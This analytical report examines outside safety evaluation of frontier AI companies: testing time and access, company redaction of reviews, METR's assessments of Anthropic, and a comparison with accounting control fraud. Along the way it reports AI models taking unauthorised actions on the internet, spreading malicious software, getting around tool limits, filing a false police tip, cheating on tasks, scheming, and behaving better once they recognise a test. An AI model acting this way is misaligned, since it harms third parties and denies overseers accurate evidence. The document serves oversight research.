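The company decides which version of the model the evaluator gets. The evaluator can usually send it questions or tasks and read the answers, much as a customer can. This access often lasts only days and rarely more than a few weeks. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of a few pilots that gave evaluators more access. In these, evaluators also saw some internal documents and the model's written reasoning, used a version trained without the usual refusals, and interviewed one member of staff. Evaluators rarely if ever saw the training data or the model's internal workings.

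A short testing period can change the result even if the evaluator is honest. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 2,000 attempts at a task, and an evaluator can run 300 attempts a working day. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ.

| Time allowed | Attempts | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
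| 5 working days | 1,500 | 53% | 47% |
| 15 working days | 4,500 | 89% | 11% |
| 40 working days | 12,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

If a company gives a strict evaluator one week instead of eight, the evaluator misses the problem almost half the time, so the company doesn't have to find a lenient one. These invented figures probably understate the effect, because they assume the evaluator already knows which task to set. In practice, evaluators spend much of their time finding the instructions and tools that bring out what a model can do. More computing power would let them run more attempts a day, but the company often controls that too, by limiting how heavily testers can use the model.

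Evaluators lose time in other ways. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that update a model halfway through a test, which makes the earlier results invalid, or that switch to a weaker version at busy times without telling anyone. Some bugs appear only after hours of testing. None of this has to be deliberate, but only the company can extend the deadline to make up for the lost time. Companies also often decline to promise that they won't train on the evaluator's questions. Such training could let the next model do well because it had already seen the answers.

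### The draft and what the public sees

The company normally reads a draft of the assessment before publication. It can correct mistakes, and it may need to remove a trade secret or a detail that would help someone build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies comment at fixed points and put their objections on record, so that readers can see how the auditor handled them.

A company's right to correct an assessor's draft can easily become a right to approve it. In its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post because METR had seen sensitive information. METR added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

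Most findings from outside evaluators reach the public through a system card, the developer's description of a new model and its own tests of it. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and Brundage and colleagues cite analyses that suggest reporting has got worse over time. If a company summarises the findings in its own words, readers depend on it both to choose the evaluator and to report what the evaluator found.

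The government institutes also publish little of what they learn. The UK institute is the most open, and has long said that its tests don't certify a model as safe. It sometimes publishes bad news. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes the incident.

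### Whether the assessor is invited back

Outsiders cannot easily see the pressure that withholding the next model puts on an evaluator. A company that stops inviting an evaluator can say its schedule was full, and nobody else could tell whether that was the real reason.

METR and Anthropic have the best-documented long relationship. Its first public review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. For another review in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. By November 2026, METR had published at least seven assessments covering Anthropic in just over a year.

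At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had accessed real computer systems without authorisation during tests. A month later, it announced that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. Anthropic was therefore choosing who would investigate it, though it might have had difficulty finding anyone better qualified.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October, six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, where they use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

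If METR was still the size that Brundage and colleagues estimated, those six people were roughly an eighth to a quarter of its staff. An accounting firm with that share of its staff on one client would worry about its independence, whether or not the client paid. Before they moved in, SE Gyges objected that METR has too few staff to be a real check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

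A long relationship also has advantages, since evaluators who know a company's systems waste less time and can tell when an answer has changed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators to limit the bias that comes with familiarity, though this would be easier if there were more evaluators.

### A standard written by the evaluators

The evaluators have tried to strengthen their own position. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, RAND, SecureBio, Transluce and AVERI, set up the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its initial standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. As Brundage and colleagues describe it:

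- An evaluator's pay must not depend on the results.
- Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- They must be free to choose their methods, including what to measure and what counts as a pass, instead of confirming that the developer's own tests work.

Shared minimum terms help evaluators mainly in negotiations with developers. A small non-profit that alone asks for an unusual right may look difficult, and the developer can go to a competitor. If every evaluator asks for the same right, the developer gains nothing by shopping around. This works only while enough evaluators refuse to go below the minimum, and a commercial firm trying to enter the market has a reason to accept weaker terms.

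AEF-1 still lets the company choose and pay its evaluator. Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether anyone follows the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) assessed twelve publicly documented evaluation projects against it, but had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were secret. Evaluators could help by publishing the relevant contract clauses with their findings, as METR now does with the terms on redaction.

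### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. It rated as "low" the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model doing important work might pursue aims its developers didn't intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this was worse than the "very low" rating in the company's previous report.

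Anthropic engaged METR to review one section of its Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and didn't have the wider access that Anthropic has since given the METR team in its offices.

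Under the terms, Anthropic could remove any passage or veto the whole review, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes to wording and methodology after Anthropic commented, but changed none of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they didn't think Anthropic had shown it. They attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. Effective safeguards might also keep a more capable successor safe, but if a model is safe only because it isn't yet capable enough to do great harm, the reassurance weakens with each new release.

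Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the methods behind it would reveal a higher risk if there was one. This is a serious criticism, because a test that would produce the same result whether or not a company is safe provides no evidence about its safety.

METR also drew on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and it could say so without revealing the examples. A finding like this is probably the most useful thing an outside reviewer can produce with confidential access, and it is also the kind a company would most want to keep private.

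METR published two more documents in November under different terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

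| METR's assessment | What METR could see | What the company could do before publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | The model and some sensitive information | Review and approve the post | Published with a note about the approval |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes to wording and methodology |
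| METR on research acceleration, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted, with a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss |

The November terms gave readers one important improvement: METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers still couldn't check the argument, but they knew that much of it was missing. Deeper access also brought heavier redaction, so although METR saw far more in November than in October, it could show readers less of what had persuaded it.

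### Rushed, hidden and missing assessments

METR's work for Anthropic is about as good as published outside assessment gets, and other cases from the same period look much worse. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its process more efficient.

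METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance. The short testing time probably made the assessment less complete, but METR still caught the model cheating on some of its tasks and published that finding.

Tight schedules continued into 2026. When Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 early that year, the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo told Anthropic that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic reported this in its system card and released the model. Apollo acted as a careful auditor should when it lacks enough evidence for an opinion. A financial auditor who did the same would cause the client serious trouble, but nothing obliges an AI company to wait until its assessor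 can reach an opinion.

In another case, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, announced a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. It didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for the test until December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2 per cent. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its role.

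Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder. It had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, and had kept back a separate set as a check. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. The score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, which was also given more computing power for each problem.

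The case shows how little readers may know about an assessor that appears fully independent, although FrontierMath is a test of mathematical ability rather than a safety audit, and OpenAI ran the December test itself. Epoch had a good reputation and no evident wish to mislead anyone, yet it accepted a clause that hid its main conflict of interest while that information mattered most.

Some developers have commissioned little or no outside assessment. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described Meta, Mistral and xAI as using outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic, and knew of no Chinese systems that outsiders had tested before release. xAI released the Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report.

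The position has improved since then. Meta joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in METR's pilot assessment in February and March 2026. In May 2026 xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed to let CAISI test their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2024. These arrangements are also voluntary, and a developer that avoids outside assessment avoids critical reviews. Anthropic received several unflattering findings in 2026 largely because it let METR assess it, and executives deciding whether to commission an assessment can presumably see that risk.

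### Whether invited critics can be trusted

Critics of these arrangements argue that a company which controls the scope and framing of an evaluation can get what it wants from an honest evaluator, and they don't usually accuse evaluators of lying. The company can ask the evaluator whether a report's reasoning is sound when the more important question is whether the company should be building the next model at all. It can also mention the evaluator's name more prominently than the evaluator's doubts. SE Gyges goes furthest, suggesting that presenting METR as a check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. Some critics want evaluators to refuse any engagement whose limits they can't disclose.

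The best reply to concerns about auditor shopping is that invited evaluators have repeatedly published findings unwelcome to their hosts. When Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic against releasing that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and explained that it had since changed the model. In October 2026, METR published a critical report on OpenAI's internal monitoring after two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks at the company with extensive access.

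METR's review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February 2026 report is a smaller example of criticism that is hard to explain if METR was trying to please Anthropic. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about what the model could do. METR found that the survey was too small and badly framed to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also recommended that readers use its original review, not the version it had updated for Anthropic's planned revisions, so correcting the report would not remove the criticism.

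These examples show that company-chosen evaluators don't always say what the company wants, but they don't show that the evaluators are unbiased. In its May 2026 review of the February report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but criticised the evidence. In the October and November reviews, it agreed that the risk was low but again criticised the evidence or the company's view of how close the models were to a threshold.

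The obvious explanation is that the risk was low and METR had evidence of its own for thinking so. In the May review, METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but later tests of the model had persuaded it. However, an evaluator that hoped to be invited back would also find it much easier to criticise a company's reasoning than to call its models dangerous. A published review in which METR rejected the company's conclusion would help separate these explanations, as would a second team with different ties reaching its own view from the same evidence.

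Counting how many published reviews are critical would give a misleading picture, because companies decide which assessments happen and often which ones the public sees. Suppose evaluators complete 100 assessments, and 40 of them contain serious criticism. If companies let half of the 60 mild ones appear but only a quarter of the 40 critical ones, the public sees 40 reviews, of which ten are critical. Those ten would show that companies allow criticism, but the critical share would look like 25 per cent when it was really 40 per cent.

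This example covers only completed assessments that companies suppressed. Evaluators may also soften a draft before the company asks, or turn down an engagement because they dislike its terms, and neither leaves a public trace. Companies that are unusually tolerant of criticism probably commission and publish more reviews, so their record is weak evidence of how other companies would behave. Anthropic's decision not to use its veto in October 2026 is good evidence about Anthropic on that occasion. If another company had used the same veto, the public could not have read the review and quite possibly would not have known it existed.

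The known scandals are an equally poor sample for estimating how common such problems are. FrontierMath became a controversy because Epoch eventually disclosed the funding, and the short deadlines became news because testers talked to a reporter. Some similar arrangements have presumably stayed secret, while uneventful assessments attract no attention. An estimate would need a list of every engagement, including those that ended without a report, and at present only the companies and their evaluators could supply it.

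## Where the comparison with accounting fraud holds and where it fails

Control fraud, in Black's sense, has five elements: an executive controls an organisation, makes a statement about it that he knows is false, needs an outside opinion to get people to believe it, profits while they do, and counts on the truth coming out late. An AI company that commissions a safety audit could reproduce some of these elements without the others. "Fraud" would then be the wrong word, even if the public were badly misled.

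| Element | At a fraudulent thrift | In a commissioned AI safety audit | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive in control | Hires the staff, the appraisers and the auditor | Picks the assessor and sets its access, or appoints whoever does | Well |
| A statement the executive knows is false | Loans and profits at inflated values | A claim about tests, incidents or safeguards | Possible for facts, unlikely for most estimates of risk |
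| An outside opinion the scheme needs | Supervisors would step in without one | Useful, but most companies can release a model without one | Poorly so far |
| Private gain | Pay and dividends before the thrift fails | Dearer shares, more customers, insurance, legal protection | Increasingly well |
| Late discovery | The loan pays its own interest for two years | Outsiders can test released models but can't see internal records | Well for internal facts only |

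### Control and late discovery

The comparison with accounting fraud applies most easily to control, because AI executives have much the same power over staff and assessors as thrift executives had. Assessors also depend on employees to explain the company's systems, and executives can dismiss those employees.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI denied that it fires people for raising concerns, and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once. Outsiders can't tell who is right,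 but either way the remaining staff may now be more guarded with evaluators.

AI executives probably have less control over information than Keating did, though. More than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a slowdown. Employees who publicly voice concern about their company's work would be less likely to help executives mislead an auditor.

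How soon the truth comes out depends on what the company is hiding. An overall estimate of catastrophic risk is the hardest claim to disprove. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year when it is really 2 per cent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5 per cent at the company's figure and 90.4 per cent at the true one. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely would, after five such years, give the company's figure a 52 per cent chance of being right, barely up from 50. A bad property loan usually comes to light much sooner, when the money set aside for interest runs out.

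### No fraudulent accounts

The main objection to the comparison is that an AI safety report doesn't involve fraudulent accounts. Lincoln booked profits on land sales that it had in effect financed itself, and anyone who traced the money could show the profits weren't real. A safety report consists mostly of test results and arguments, and its central claim is a judgement about what a model might do. The company often admits how uncertain that judgement is.

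Executives also often don't know the true risk. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. It said then that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In August, while assembling files for METR, its staff noticed that the search had missed some records. Those records included a fourth break-in, from January.

In September Anthropic corrected its explanation. It now thought that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. It also acknowledged that its testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its executives apparently didn't know about the January break-in for about seven months and, if so, they could not have been lying about it during that time.

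AI executives would also suffer in a catastrophe, and some of them warn about one, whereas an executive running a control fraud would want investors to stay calm. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei saying that if a slowdown bought even an extra year or two for safety work, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next month Senator Bernie Moreno accused him of taking an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

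Outsiders can also check some of an AI company's product, because anyone can test a released model. If a company claims that its model refuses to help with some kind of cyberattack, a hobbyist might disprove that within days. The people who bought American Continental's bonds at Lincoln's branches had no practical way to examine the thrift's loans.

A lenient opinion about AI safety needn't be false, either. An accountant who approves a fictitious sale has broken a rule, but the standards for assessing AI safety are what Brundage and colleagues call "nascent", so an assessor who thinks two weeks of testing is enough usually hasn't broken one.

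A thrift couldn't operate for long without appraisals and audits, but an AI company that expects a bad safety audit can usually decide not to have one. Since nobody requires the certificate, the company would have little reason to risk corrupting an assessor to get it.

Together, these objections are enough to reject the claim that AI companies are probably doing what Keating did. They are weaker against the narrower claim that executives with something to hide could use a chosen assessor to help hide it.

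### What a company could conceal

An executive who can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe still knows whether the company skipped a test that its own safety framework required, and whether staff reported incidents that the public hasn't heard about. The executive also knows whether monitoring covers only part of what the company's AI agents do, and whether an unfavourable test came just before the favourable one that the company published. These are matters of fact, so a company can lie about them.

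A company can commit fraud without falsifying its accounts. In 2022, a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors, largely over false claims about what its technology could do. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the logos of two drug companies to reports Theranos had written itself. This made it look as though those companies had endorsed the technology, without Theranos having to shop for a favourable evaluator.

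Outsiders who test a released model can't discover most of these facts. A tester might show that a safeguard fails, but not that the company knew it would fail. The company may also have more capable models that it uses only internally.

Anthropic's own disclosures give an idea of how much outsiders miss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's model Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic attributed most of this to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an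 obstacle when it should have stopped (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it filed a false tip on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model filed the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police, whose website had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

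Anthropic found and disclosed these incidents itself, and they are not evidence of fraud. As far as outsiders can tell, the company didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days. It then took nine days to tell the police, which may have been too slow but was not a cover-up. Still, the police learned of the tip only from Anthropic. If executives at another company had found something similar and kept quiet, the police would probably never have known.

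Readers also had to rely on Anthropic's assessment of how serious the incidents were. The company said they'd had "minimal real-world impact" but didn't name the organisations involved, partly because those organisations asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but a company with worse incidents could give them too. In this case, the police published their own account, so the public could partly check at least one incident.

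Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's hacking incidents if the companies had stayed silent. That is mostly right, although Hugging Face's own security team noticed the attack on it. Victims who spot an intruder may complain, but they won't learn about a skipped test or a gap in monitoring. (Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed independent verifiers, so he has an interest in the answer.)

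### What a favourable opinion is worth

A favourable safety opinion is worth more to a company that sells its shares to the public. To use invented figures, suppose a company sells $80 billion of new shares and reassurance about safety raises the price by 1 per cent. The company would collect about $800 million more, over a thousand times the estimated cost of a limited audit. Nobody has measured what a safety opinion adds to a share price, but even a much smaller increase would exceed the cost of the audit.

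Executives of a private company may find it hard to sell their shares, so a scandal three years away would still cost them money. After a listing, once the shares trade freely and any initial ban on insider sales has ended, they can sell before the bad news arrives. Their position is then a little more like that of the thrift owners in Akerlof and Romer's model, who took their money out before the thrift failed. But a listing also gives the company thousands of shareholders who can sue.

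Executives would suffer in a catastrophe, but they would bear so little of the total harm that they could still gain financially by risking one. Suppose an executive owns 1 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion. Hiding a bad test result lets the company release a model before its rivals, which raises the company's value by 0.2 per cent and earns the executive $20 million. The early release also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The executive's expected financial loss from that added risk is $10 million, half the gain, while everyone else's expected loss is $10 billion.

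The executive in this example comes out $10 million ahead. Fear of death could outweigh that gain, but most catastrophes would leave the executive alive. Conscience and fear of prison could also outweigh it, as they presumably do for most thrift executives.

The companies' public warnings about AI don't settle the question of motive. Burke reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* that the warnings had led people to ask what the companies stood to gain, at a time when both were trying to influence how governments would control AI. A chief executive can sincerely believe that AI in general is dangerous and still hide a particular fault in the company's own safeguards. A certificate that sets one company apart from the others may even be worth more if the public is frightened, though I don't think that makes the warnings insincere.

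Customers and insurers could also make a favourable opinion valuable. Freedman and Hadfield point out that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. If safety audits provided one, a favourable audit could lower a company's premium or let it buy cover it couldn't otherwise get. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to build audits into their purchasing rules and to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. These are sensible ideas, but they would weaken the objection that a company can skip an audit. The more a company needs a favourable opinion, the more its position resembles that of a thrift that needed an appraisal for every loan.

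An outside opinion may also offer legal protection. California forbids AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, contains a similar ban. For large developers, that ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

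Under the Illinois wording, a developer could break the law without committing fraud, by making an unreasonable statement it sincerely believed. But a favourable review is good evidence that a statement was reasonable. An executive who chose a lenient reviewer could cite the review in court, and the other side would have to show why the executive chose that reviewer. In Akerlof and Romer's terms, the review lowers the expected legal cost of deception.

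The same bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but most of its definitions of such incidents require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The false murder tip wouldn't have qualified, and the four break-ins probably wouldn't have either, so a company could keep incidents like these private without breaking that rule.

### Auditors and appraisers

The savings and loan frauds used auditors and appraisers for different jobs. An auditor compares a company's statements with its records and with accounting rules, and may find that a statement is false. An appraiser estimates an uncertain value, and two honest appraisers can look at the same building and disagree by 10 per cent. The professions overlap, because a bank's auditor also has to judge estimates such as the loss reserve. It is therefore more useful to sort the claims than the people who check them.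 These invented examples show how the claims in one safety report could differ:

| Claim by an AI company | Closer to | What would make it false | How an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We completed every required test before release" | An audit | A required test was late or never happened | Compare dated test logs with the framework |
| "Staff review every serious alert within a day" | An audit | Some alerts waited longer | Draw a random sample of alerts |
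| "Our monitoring would catch most sabotage" | Both | It misses most of it | Plant known examples and count how many it catches |
| "The risk of catastrophe is low" | An appraisal | The risk is high, though nobody may be able to show it | Make a separate estimate from the same evidence |

The best-known safety reports mainly make claims of the last kind. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic wrote "we argue" to introduce its conclusion that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, wording a company would not use to report its bank balance. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have also concentrated on whether the evidence supports the company's estimate, so in this respect they are more like appraisals than audits.

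A company can therefore mislead the public without committing fraud, by choosing an honest assessor who happens to be optimistic. A safety assessor also has less evidence to use than a property appraiser. The appraiser can look up what similar buildings sold for, and a later sale will show roughly how good the estimate was. There is no record of catastrophes caused by similar AI models, and a few years without a catastrophe would hardly show whether a risk estimate was good.

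Fraud can still enter an appraisal through the facts the appraiser relies on, as it did with the sham land sales at Empire Savings. An AI assessor who accepts the company's account of its monitoring could be misled in the same way. An honest estimate based on false records might serve a dishonest executive better than a corrupt estimate, because the assessor would defend it sincerely.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can be legally misleading if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful when its own lawyers have advised otherwise. By analogy, a company might be liable if it told investors that an outside reviewer considered its models safe but left out that two other reviewers disagreed, even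 if the favourable reviewer was sincere. It would be much harder to challenge a company that quietly chose one optimistic reviewer at the start.

### A model that behaves differently under test

A fraudulent executive knows the truth, but an AI model could mislead both the executive and the auditor by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Finance has no real equivalent. A rogue trader can deceive both his managers and their auditor, but a building doesn't change when an appraiser inspects it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are more similar, because their software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do that, though, whereas an AI model could learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

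Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks of a certain kind, but recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. A tester would see misbehaviour in about 0.1 per cent of runs, and would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 runs. Having a regulator pick and pay the assessor wouldn't solve this problem, because that assessor would do no better with the same tests.

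The most serious of Anthropic's four break-ins gives some reason to worry. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers install code from, and 15 real systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

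Anthropic then tested new monitors on the incident records. The monitors read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers, so it may admit less to an auditor.

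Anthropic attributed all this to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task, so the incident isn't a clear example of a model trying to deceive its testers. But Anthropic has published case studies of AI agents that altered records, mislabelled transcripts or tried to shape an evaluation. Such behaviour could corrupt the evidence an auditor relies on, because companies increasingly use models to do the checking. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents to 481 million records, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

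Outside testers can still catch a lot. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these occurred in nine of the institute's 43 test runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the result doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

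An executive who sincerely relies on a misleading test hasn't committed fraud. That changes if staff have warned that the model seems to recognise the test and the executive publishes the result without disclosing the warning. Anthropic was honest when it reported in its system card that Apollo couldn't learn much from testing Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

### What would show control fraud

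To prove control fraud at an AI company, an investigator would have to connect a false statement with what an executive knew at the time. The clearest evidence would be an internal message in which the executive discussed a failed test or a serious incident, dated before a public report that denied it. Other useful evidence would include:

- logs or incident records that someone altered before the assessor saw them
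- proof that staff knowingly gave the assessor a safer model than the one the company released
- messages showing that the company dropped an assessor because of a finding and hid that finding from the next one
- large share sales by executives after they learned of a problem and before the public did

Most of these could have an innocent explanation. Executives often sell shares on a schedule they set months earlier, and a company may update a model during a test because a better version is ready. Investigators would need records from the time to tell the difference. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification.

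The public accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents contain no evidence of this kind. Anthropic's July explanation was partly wrong, but the company corrected it within six weeks and released the record of the worst incident for others to study. The dismissed OpenAI researchers allege that the company punished people for working with outside assessors. If true, this is serious and would show executives using their control, but it wouldn't show that they made a false statement about safety.

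The lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring, because control fraud is hard to see from outside while it is happening. Federal examiners had a legal right to inspect Lincoln's files, yet the thrift stayed open for more than a year after they began investigating. No American agency routinely examines AI companies' files in that way.

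## Audit laws that let the company choose

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Once the audits start in 2028, a company that expects a bad one can't skip it, but it will still hire and pay the auditor.

Two better-known state laws don't require audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 also requires them to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

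### Illinois: an audit of the company's own promises

The version of Illinois bill SB 315 that the state Senate passed requires some AI developers to "retain a third party" as an auditor every year. The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It doesn't need a licence, and no official has to approve the developer's choice.

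Under the Illinois bill, the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. Neither rule removes the auditor's incentive to please the company in order to win next year's contract. The bill doesn't define a financial interest. Owning the client's shares surely counts, but a separate consulting contract may not. Desai warns about firms that help design the controls they later review. The bill doesn't clearly forbid this, and it doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

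The bill sets part of the audit's scope, which is more than most AI contracts do. The auditor checks compliance with one section, which requires the developer to write and follow a safety framework. That section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so on a plain reading the auditor has to check those statements too. But the duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

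The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its use of outside assessors, but the company decides what to promise on each. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will test every new model for four weeks, and another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both give outsiders three days, only the first has broken its framework. It could also be fined, since the bill penalises developers that don't follow their own frameworks, and this gives companies a reason to promise less.

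The bill lets the auditor see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but it doesn't mention interviews with staff or use of the company's systems. The company may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying, to protect trade secrets or security. These restrictions might prevent a leak, but an auditor who can't keep copies will find it hard to defend a critical finding later, and nobody else will be able to check how the auditor reached a favourable one.

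The audit report must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. These rules are useful because a partner whose name is on a bad opinion bears more of the blame than an anonymous member of a large firm. Such anonymity was part of the problem at Andersen.

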